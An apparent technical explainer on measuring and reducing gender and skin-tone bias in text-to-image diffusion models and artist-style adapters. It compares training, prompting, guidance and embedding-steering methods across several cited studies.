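The Runway researchers also varied the mix of skin tones in the training set. Originally, 81% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures showed light skin and 18% showed dark skin. Training on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin reversed the skew, to 81% dark and 13% light. Training on a balanced set of 35,600 pictures gave 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark.

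These figures are approximate because the software that judged skin tone agreed with human labels only 63.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for gender. The researchers used this software both to sort the training pictures and to score the results. The balanced set was also three times as large as the others.

Training on synthetic images didn't make the output look worse. In 64.1% of paired comparisons, people preferred the faces from the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. This may be because the training images came from SDXL, a stronger model, and some of its look carried over. Inheriting SDXL's look is welcome in a general-purpose model but a problem in an adapter meant to reproduce an artist's style.

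Suppose the harbour adapter's maker adds 13 synthetic pictures of men to reach 20 pictures of each gender. If the base model draws them from a prompt such as "an oil portrait of a fisherman", they won't be in the painter's style. They would make up about a quarter of the 53 pictures but 13 of the 20 pictures of men, so the adapter could learn to draw women with the painter's brushwork and men with the base model's.

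A better method is to train a first adapter on the real paintings, use it to generate pictures of men in the painter's style, and add the most convincing ones to the set for a second round of training. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a related approach in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* to make balanced training pictures for image classifiers. Untuned Stable Diffusion often failed to match the original data, and fine-tuning it with LoRA and DreamBooth on real pictures of each group worked better on average. Also adding some synthetic pictures of women to the painter's set would help keep any leftover artificial look from being linked to men. With any method, the synthetic men should appear indoors as well as on the quay, or the set will keep its link between gender and setting.

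### SDXL-Inc

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes SDXL-Inc, a system of 12 adapters, one for each combination of six races and two genders. The software picks an adapter at random for each picture, so no single model has to learn a balanced mix.

The researchers divided 32 professions into 21 for training and 11 for testing. For each combination of race and gender, such as Asian women, they used SDXL to generate close-up portraits of people in the 21 training professions. The prompts included race and gender, but the captions used for fine-tuning named only the profession. Each adapter therefore learned to generate its assigned group in response to a neutral prompt like "a photo of a pilot". An artist's adapter picks up the gender of the sitters through the same process, but here the researchers used it deliberately.

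They then generated 10,000 pictures per profession. These are six of the 11 professions that the adapters hadn't seen in training:

| Profession | Women in SDXL | Women in SDXL-Inc |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Geologist | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Musician | 1.2% | 51.3% |
| Accountant | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Journalist | 26.0% | 48.6% |
| Singer | 66.5% | 50.0% |

The share of women ranged from 48.6% to 51.3% across the 11 unseen professions and from 48.8% to 52.2% across the 21 training professions. This even split is partly built in, because half of the adapters generate women and the software picks an adapter at random. Adapters trained on pilots and doctors also generated their assigned gender when prompted for a firefighter, which is more informative than the even split.

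The doctors were less evenly distributed by race. A perfect result would have been 16.7% for each group, but the classifier labelled only 5.7% of them as Latinx and labelled 27.7% as Middle Eastern. Some of this is probably classifier error, since the classifier found Latinx faces drawn by SDXL unusually hard to recognise. The adapters also worked less well with more complicated prompts. The images showed the intended race 87% of the time with prompts for a person with the Eiffel Tower in the background, but only 60% of the time with prompts for a person with green hair and glasses.

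Even with equal numbers of people from each group, the people within a group can all look alike. To measure this, AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 SDXL pictures per race and calculated how similar each face was to the others of the same race. White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards and wore traditional clothes.

To make faces of the same race less alike, the researchers trained a separate model, SDXL-Div, on real photographs from Flickr, with race stated in each caption. The average similarity among Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and among Latinx faces from 0.54 to 0.39. The researchers published no such figure for SDXL-Inc. Its adapters were trained on images generated by SDXL, so its faces are probably as similar to each other as SDXL's, and may be more so.

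The same design would be awkward for the harbour painter, because the adapter for men would have only seven pictures to learn from. The two adapters would also learn different palettes, warm for women and grey for men, and choosing between them at random would preserve the link between gender and palette.

### Training toward a target split

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) adjust the model according to the mix of people in its own output, instead of using a balanced set of pictures. They do this with what they call a distributional alignment loss.

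The model generates 24 pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. Suppose 20 look like men and four like women, and the target distribution is 50/50. The software ranks the pictures from most to least likely to show a woman. It then works out which gender each picture should have if the batch were a random sample from the target distribution, changing as few pictures as possible. The top ten get the target "woman". Four of them already show women, so training pushes the model to change the other six. The bottom ten get the target "man", which they already meet. The middle four could reasonably be either, so the loss leaves them out.

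In symbols, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \log p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures in the batch, $S$ is the set of pictures whose target is at least 80% certain, and $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target gender of picture $i$. The loss is large when a picture clearly shows the other gender. Two further terms keep each picture close to what the original model drew from the same noise and keep the faces realistic.

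The training signal has to pass back through about 20 denoising steps. The exact calculation becomes unstable, and in a trial, training with it made no progress after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues solved this by ignoring how each step affects the others. Training still took about 48 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards.

Researchers trained a Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the difference between the shares of women and men, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single gender. It fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which corresponds to the majority gender's share falling from about 83% to about 61%. Some of the remaining score is sampling noise, since even a balanced model would score about 0.10 with 60 pictures per prompt.

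They also compared different parts of the model:

| Part trained | Gender bias | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | |
| Five word vectors added to the prompt | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Image network | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Text encoder and image network | 0.17 | 0.80 |

Training both the text encoder and the image network gave the lowest bias score, but Shen and colleagues recommend training only the text encoder or the added word vectors. Training the image network sometimes damaged skin texture. It also made the model more likely to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and a person saw as the other. This may be why training the image network could match the score from training the text encoder while changing the pictures much less. Changes to the text encoder act on the meaning of the prompt, so they are more likely to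 produce a person who is visibly different.

The correction carried over to prompts that name an art style, but was weaker. One version of the model was trained to balance gender and race together using plain photo prompts. Its gender bias averaged 0.16 on unseen occupations and 0.32 on 40 more varied prompts taken from real captions. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." the score fell from 0.80 to 0.23, but for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" it fell only from 0.76 to 0.59. A model trained with 150 such prompts added reduced the bias on 19 others only from 0.41 to 0.31.

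The correction had mixed results when a prompt named an artist. When asked for a painting of a woman by Mandy Jurgens, the corrected model drew more Asian women than before but no more Black or Indian women. The lead author also thought some cartoon illustrations became noisier, based on a small number of pictures. A maker could in principle combine a text-encoder correction with a style adapter that changes only the image network. The study didn't test this, and further tuning can weaken other kinds of gender correction.

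### How little data a correction needs

Sometimes a small set of pictures, rather than tens of thousands, is enough to balance a model. Gal and colleagues got more varied pictures of doctors by learning one new word from a small, deliberately mixed set. AlDahoul and colleagues retrained ITI-GEN, an earlier method that learns a few word vectors for each group, on 50 photographs of women and 50 of men. It then produced equal numbers of women and men for the prompt "a photo of a person". A small set can therefore reduce a skew or create one, depending on what it contains. But ITI-GEN was much less reliable when the prompt differed from its training. When the prompt described a mechanic with a guitar, the pictures showed the intended race only 39% of the time.

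In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared groups of pictures. Preference training usually compares two pictures and favours the better one, which can't correct a gender skew because a picture of a female engineer is no better or worse than one of a male engineer. For each occupation, the preferred group contained six pictures, showing women and men of three races, and the rejected group came from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. Wang and colleagues used 40 occupations for training, or about 240 preferred pictures, and ten for testing.

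The Simpson index used to score the results is the chance that two randomly drawn pictures show different genders. Its maximum for two genders is 0.5.

| Training | Gender diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.110 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced pictures | 0.318 |
| Preference training on pairs | 0.283 |
| Preference training on groups | 0.353 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced pictures, and comparing groups added a little more. Even the best score is equivalent to a model showing one gender in 77% of its pictures, so training on a few hundred pictures reduced the skew but did not remove it.

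Some newer methods avoid retraining. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal signals during image generation, and report reducing the average gap from parity by up to 87% across four models. Such an approach may make a large balanced training set unnecessary for someone who only wants to correct a general-purpose model. But the maker of a style adapter has to choose training images anyway, so balancing them is still worthwhile.

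### Choosing the target

All of these methods need a target gender ratio, and most studies use 50/50. At least three ratios would be reasonable for the harbour adapter. The workforce figures in the table are invented.

| Target | "a person" | "a person working at a trade" | "an engineer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% women | 50% | 50% |
| Workforce statistics | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| The artist's own record | 68% | 10% | No engineers in the paintings |

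The artist's record suits a museum that wants new pictures to resemble the painter's world. However, it can't provide a target for roles the artist never painted, and it reproduces the exclusion of women from roles at the time. Workforce statistics suit pictures meant to be realistic, but they differ between countries and change over time. Parity is the easiest to check, and it suits a user who doesn't want the pictures to suggest who belongs in a job.

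AlDahoul and colleagues found some evidence that the gender mix in pictures of workers can affect people's beliefs about a profession. They showed people six pictures of workers in a profession, such as accountants, then asked what percentage of people in that job in the United States are men. Those who saw three women and three men gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw six men gave higher ones. The researchers describe the lower estimates as less biased, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Participants also answered right after seeing the pictures, so the effect may not last.

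For many base models, the direction of the correction matters more than the choice of target. SDXL generated no women among 10,000 firefighters, so the share of women would have to rise whether the target was parity or the real workforce share. The choice between these targets starts to matter once the generated share approaches the real one.

A target can be an uneven split. Shen and colleagues trained a model to draw 25% of people as older, roughly 40 and above, while also balancing gender and race, and it reached 24.8% on average. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example with 70% men. Correcting one attribute can skew another. When Shen and colleagues balanced only gender and race, the share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, so it helps to check age when setting a target for gender.

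Balancing the tuning set lets an adapter's maker choose the gender proportions for everyone who downloads it, whereas SDXL-Inc lets each user set them. Makers could list the measured share of women in their adapter's images for a few common prompts, so that users who want a different split know to ask for it.

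## Reducing bias through prompts and generation settings

Someone who downloads an adapter controls the prompt and the settings but can't change the training images. The simplest fix is to name the attribute, so a user who wants a woman in the picture can write "a female engineer, V style". Because this works one picture at a time, a user who wants a mixed set also has to decide how many prompts will mention each gender.

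### Adding attributes to the prompt

A short script can add "female" or "male" to each prompt at random, in chosen proportions. Small batches can still be lopsided. With equal odds, eight or more of ten prompts will specify the same gender about 11% of the time. A fixed quota of five prompts for each gender avoids this.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a quota system in which the user chooses a target, such as equal shares or a country's workforce statistics. The language model GPT-4o looks up the statistics, lists its sources and confidence, and writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". An image model then draws each group in the chosen proportion. For prompts with no reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person", the system defaults to equal shares of six skin-tone types.

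The researchers tested this on 30 occupations and six other descriptions, with 50 pictures per prompt for each target. They measured skin tone, but for gender they only showed example pictures. In the main model, Realistic Vision v5.1, one light skin type made up 69% of the pictures of high-status workers such as doctors and judges. When the target was equal shares, that type fell to 27%, and the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. For low-status jobs such as janitor, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%.

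Two older methods did worse than no intervention on the same model. EntiGen, which changes the prompt with hard-coded wording, produced dark skin in 78% of pictures of high-status workers and 93% of pictures of low-status workers, against a target of one third. ITI-GEN, which adds learned word vectors, also produced mostly dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute the skew to captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so "dark skin" in a prompt has a much stronger effect than "light skin".

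Models may also respond unevenly to words for gender, since Seshadri and colleagues found that captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. A weak response to "male mechanic" does no harm in a base model that draws mechanics as men anyway. It would matter in an adapter that draws mostly women, because users would need the word "male" to get images of men.

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) report better results for EntiGen in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it reduced a gender imbalance score from 0.85 to 0.42 and racial imbalance slightly, from 0.63 to 0.55. A rewriting rule that works for one model and attribute can evidently fail for another, so users should measure the results on the model they plan to use.

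### Prompts about particular people and periods

Automatic prompt rewriting can also change pictures that should stay as they are. In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini chatbot after users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that the tuning meant to show a range of people had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

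A rule that leaves stated attributes alone would not have prevented this, because "a 1943 German soldier" only implies race, through the date and the country. A script for the harbour adapter should therefore skip prompts that contain a name, a date or a historical event, and add attributes only to generic descriptions such as "an engineer". Some cases will remain debatable. A user who asks for "a ship's crew in 1890" may want historical accuracy or just the period clothing.

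### Hidden instructions in newer models

Several newer image models use a language model to read the prompt. A hidden instruction, called a system prompt, typically tells the language model to interpret the request and add useful visual detail. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this step also adds assumptions about people.

Researchers wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a long description, and generated ten pictures per prompt with each of eight models. Four of the models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, used a language model to process prompts. These four followed prompts more closely on average, but their pictures were also more skewed at every level of detail. When the researchers converted the models' internal representations of neutral prompts back into text, the text often contained gendered words that the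 user had not written. The attributes in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time.

Park and colleagues then tried several changes. The table shows bias averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance for prompts that named only an occupation. A score of 0 means even representation, and 1 means the greatest possible skew.

| Change | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.859 | 0.857 |
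| Remove the system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Add a fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewrite the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt helped very little, so most of the skew has another source. The fixed fairness instruction made both models slightly worse. FairPro, the method the paper proposes, has the language model identify the stereotypes each prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to counter them. It slowed generation by 5% in Qwen-Image and 23% in SANA1.5, and SANA1.5's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

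Rewriting the user's prompt barely helped in Park and colleagues' study, although it worked well for Nizam and Davis, probably because the rewrites added different things. In an example from Park and colleagues, "a doctor" became "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't name any group. Nizam and Davis wrote a separate prompt for each group. With only a general request for diversity, the model can still generate the same kind of person every time.

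FairPro lowered Qwen-Image's gender bias score from 0.925 to 0.816 and SANA1.5's from 0.906 to 0.771. Both models improved but remained strongly skewed, however the score is interpreted. The researchers used three gender categories, so if the score treats all three as equally desirable, even a model that draws half women and half men would score about 0.5.

Specifying one attribute in a prompt, such as gender, increased bias in the others on average. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair, although it didn't mention race or hair.

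In a comparison of an adapter with its base model, the system prompt is therefore one more setting to keep the same.

### Why a prompt can fail on a tuned model

An adapter can interfere with an attribute prompt in two ways. It may override the gender word, so that "a man, V style" still produces a woman. This is most likely if the training captions left out the sitters' gender. It may also get the gender right but base the rest of the image on the paintings. The harbour adapter might draw "a female engineer" seated in lamplight and "a male engineer" standing on the quay, so the images could show equal numbers of women and men and still be stereotyped.

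If the adapter only sometimes ignores the word, a different mix of prompts can compensate. Let $s$ be the share of "woman" prompts that produce women, and $f$ the share of "man" prompts that produce women anyway. To get a share $p$ of women in the output, the user should write "woman" in this proportion of the prompts:

$$q = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the harbour adapter always draws a woman when the prompt specifies one, but also draws a woman for 40% of prompts for a man. An even mix of prompts would then give 70% women. To get equal numbers of men and women in the pictures, the share of prompts for a woman, $q$, should be (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 17%, so five in six prompts should be for a man. If prompts for a man produced women 60% of the time, no mix of these prompts could bring the share of women down to 50%. The user would then have to reduce the adapter's strength,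 which also weakens the style, or discard some of the pictures of women.

Prompts should describe pose and clothing explicitly. "A woman in overalls standing at a workbench, V style" leaves the adapter less to fill in than "a female engineer, V style". If every prompt in a batch uses that wording, all the women will be standing at workbenches, so the script should also vary pose and clothing, using the same list for both genders.

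None of the studies of prompts and settings discussed here tested an adapter trained on one artist's work. Nizam and Davis came closest by testing Realistic Vision v5.1, a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper doesn't describe it that way. Prompts that clearly named a group still worked on this model. But its developer tuned it for realistic photographs in general, a much broader goal than imitating one painter's style.

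The same paper incidentally compares the two models. With ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned model, Realistic Vision, was considerably more skewed than Stable Diffusion 1.5, at least in skin tone. Its average distance from an even mix of skin tones was 0.129, compared with 0.039. These scores are only a rough guide, because some don't match the percentages in the paper's text. By the paper's formula, Realistic Vision's pictures of high-status workers should score at least 0.227, but the table gives 0.179.

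### Fair Diffusion

A program can steer the picture while the model generates it, without changing the user's prompt. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind. A lookup table determines which prompts need steering. For each picture, the software randomly pushes either toward "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. A 50% chance of each should give an even split, and a 70% chance of pushing toward one gender should give about 70% of that gender.

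The researchers tested the steering method with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 150 occupations, 86 of which leaned toward men and 64 toward women. After steering, the median share of women in both groups was between 46% and 54%, though some occupations remained unbalanced. The person in each picture changed, but the composition mostly stayed the same. "Dishwasher" was especially hard to steer because the word also means a machine. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results.

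Later comparisons are less favourable to Fair Diffusion. Nizam and Davis found that it improved the balance of skin tones for high-status and moderate-status jobs but worsened it for low-status ones. Kim and colleagues list a gender imbalance of 0.79 with Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.73 without it, which seems to contradict the original result, although they used only six occupations and a different prompt. Their supplement also gives identical baseline figures for two versions of Stable Diffusion, so at least one set is probably a mistake and the comparison may not be reliable.

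Fair Diffusion doesn't change any weights, so a user could run it with an adapter. Steering toward "male person" would then depend on how the adapted model represents men. If the model associates men with a grey sea, the steering would add the sea as well.

### What the guidance scale does

Ordinary guidance works in a similar way. At each step, the model estimates how to change the picture with the prompt and again without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. Roos and colleagues write the result as

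$$\tilde{s} = s_c + w\,(s_c - s_\varnothing)$$

where $s_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $s_\varnothing$ is the estimate without it, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $w$ is 0, the model simply follows the prompt. Most Stable Diffusion software displays $1 + w$, so the common setting of 7.5 means that $w$ is 6.5.

In an idealised model, guidance changes the probability of a picture $x$ for the prompt $c$ to

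$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto \frac{p(x \mid c)^{1+w}}{p(x)^{w}}$$

Suppose the model can draw only two pictures, one of a woman and one of a man. It draws the woman 70% of the time with the prompt and 50% of the time without it. With $w = 1$, the woman gets a weight of 0.7² / 0.5 = 0.98 and the man gets 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18. The share of women is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.18), or about 84%.

Guidance doesn't always favour the majority. The result depends on how the prompt's share compares with the share when there is no prompt.

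| Women without the prompt | Women with the prompt | After guidance, $w = 1$ | After guidance, $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 38% | 4% |

In the bottom row, the prompt "an engineer" makes the model less likely to draw a woman than it would be without a prompt, and guidance amplifies this effect until most of the engineers are men. This could matter for a style adapter, because training on portraits of women may also change what the model draws without a prompt. A higher guidance scale might then increase the share of women for some prompts and decrease it for others.

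Real samplers only approximate the formula. They apply guidance separately at each noise level and take a limited number of steps, so the actual shares can differ a lot from those in the table. The formula is useful for explaining a shift, but measuring one still requires counting the generated pictures.

### Evidence on guidance and samplers

Roos and colleagues tested these settings on small models they trained on deliberately skewed data. One set contained faces, with women in 95% of the "young" pictures and men in 95% of the "old" ones. Others contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually had its own colour. Because the researchers knew the exact skew, they could tell whether a setting made the output more or less skewed than the training data.

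| Setting | Effect on bias in the small models |
|---|---|
| Higher guidance scale | Usually higher |
| More steps | Higher, but mainly with samplers that add fresh noise |
| More fresh noise at each step | Higher |
| Fresh noise only at the very start or very end | Almost none |

The output could be less skewed than the training data with low guidance and few steps, but it was more skewed with high guidance. In one test on digits, changing only the number of steps moved the share of pictures with the expected colour from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in quality. Fresh noise affected the output midway through generation, when the model was settling the background colour. Roos and colleagues suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common result, so a random disturbance is more likely to push a picture onto one of those paths than off one.

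In the digit tests with ten colours, strong guidance exaggerated the vivid colours, but the grey that belonged to the digit 9 disappeared. This exception fits the idealised formula, because guidance pushes pictures away from the average and grey was close to the average of all ten colours. The researchers therefore studied guidance on a simpler set with only red and green.

When they tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 by generating images of lawyers, they varied the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise but not the guidance scale. As the number of steps increased, scores from the preference model HPSv2 rose at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising even after that point.

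Using fewer steps is therefore an easy improvement, but a very small one. Even at the least biased setting, about 95% of the lawyers were men. A lower guidance scale may have a larger effect on some models, but the pictures match the prompt less closely and often look worse. With an adapter, lowering the scale would probably also weaken the style, since the trigger word is part of the prompt.

### Two methods that steer the prompt's vectors

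DebFilter and Text Embedding Steering (TES) both change the numerical form of the prompt rather than the model's weights. DebFilter adds the same correction every time, while TES calculates a new one for each image.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, built their correction from three occupations, CEO, firefighter and driver. For each one, they compared a neutral prompt such as "a person who works as a CEO" with a version that stated the gender. In every cross-attention layer, they calculated how the vector for "CEO" would have to change for the neutral prompt to act like the gendered one. They combined these changes into one offset per occupation and averaged the three:

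$$\tilde{c}_m = c_m + \Delta\bar{c}$$

Here $c_m$ is the vector for the word that describes the person, and $\Delta\bar{c}$ is the average offset. Adding the offset to $c_m$ makes the person more likely to be a woman, and subtracting it makes the person more likely to be a man. The offsets for different occupations pointed in similar directions, so three examples can work for many occupations. The user chooses what share of the pictures to change. If a prompt describes two people, the user can apply the offset to just one of them, such as the doctor in "a doctor and a nurse".

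Lee and Kim tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 120 pictures per occupation, usually applying the offset to half of them. The table shows their scores converted to the share of the more common gender.

| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 100% | 53% |
| Engineer | 94% | 53% |
| Nurse | 98% | 53% |
| Farmer | 98% | 73% |
| Janitor | 98% | 93% |
| Secretary | 100% | 93% |
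| Accountant | 55% | 78% |

The offset hardly changed the gender split for janitors and secretaries, so it doesn't work for every word. If 55% of the accountants are women and the offset turns half of those women into men, only about 28% of the accountants will be women. Lee and Kim describe such increases in bias as a sign of inconsistent effects, but most of this one comes from changing too many pictures. Changing about 9% of the women would have produced an even split. A user therefore has to measure the starting split before choosing how many pictures to change.

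The paper's results for some occupations also differ between tables, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any single occupation. For example, after the correction, dentists are almost perfectly balanced in one table and slightly more skewed than before in another.

TES, the method by Kim and colleagues, checks each picture as it forms. It starts with quick previews, which it ranks by how strongly CLIP associates them with each gender, and it assigns half of them to each. During the first half of generation, the software repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like. CLIP compares that estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person", and the software adjusts the prompt's vectors to reduce the loss

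$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{target}}/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{opp}}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{opp}}$ are the picture's similarities to the assigned gender and the other one, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Two further terms keep the picture close to the original prompt and the adjustment small.

Across six occupations, TES lowered gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.73 to 0.09 in version 1.5. Nearly all the improvement came from the repeated adjustments. In a separate test, a single early adjustment reduced the score only from 0.82 to 0.81, so a correction that isn't based on the developing image may not last through generation. A standard measure of image realism improved with the main prompt but worsened with a slightly different one, so the effect on quality is unclear.

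TES is also slow. It took 37 seconds to generate a picture on a high-end consumer graphics card, compared with about 3 seconds normally, and used nearly three times as much memory. At that rate, 500 pictures would take more than five hours instead of less than half an hour. DebFilter only adds a stored offset vector to the prompt, so it should need almost no extra time or memory once someone has calculated that vector.

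### Using these methods with an adapter

Neither paper tested a fine-tuned model. Both methods could in principle run on an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, because an adapter leaves the model's basic structure in place, but they would probably have different problems.

DebFilter is easier to try. The user could start with the base model's offset, but an adapter that changes the attention layers may alter the offset's effect, so it would be safer to calculate a new one from the adapted model. That calculation copies the effect of a prompt such as "a male engineer, V style", so if the word "male" has no effect on the adapted model's images, the offset won't either.

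TES doesn't have this weakness, since it checks the picture and keeps adjusting it if the person still looks like the wrong gender. But it relies on CLIP to assess a half-finished painting, and CLIP makes more mistakes when the style is far from photography. TES might also reach the target gender partly by weakening the style. The term that protects the original prompt uses CLIP to compare the picture with the text, and CLIP wasn't trained on the invented word V, so the term can protect "engineer" but not the harbour painter's brushwork. Comparing corrected pictures with uncorrected ones from the same starting noise would show whether the style weakens.

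Prompts that name the gender and vary the pose and setting are a sensible first step for most adapter users, because they take no extra software and the user can see immediately whether they work. DebFilter becomes useful when the picture needs to change but the prompt can't be reworded, for example in an app where other people write the prompts. TES is worth the overhead mainly when the adapter ignores the gender words and the user needs only a few pictures.
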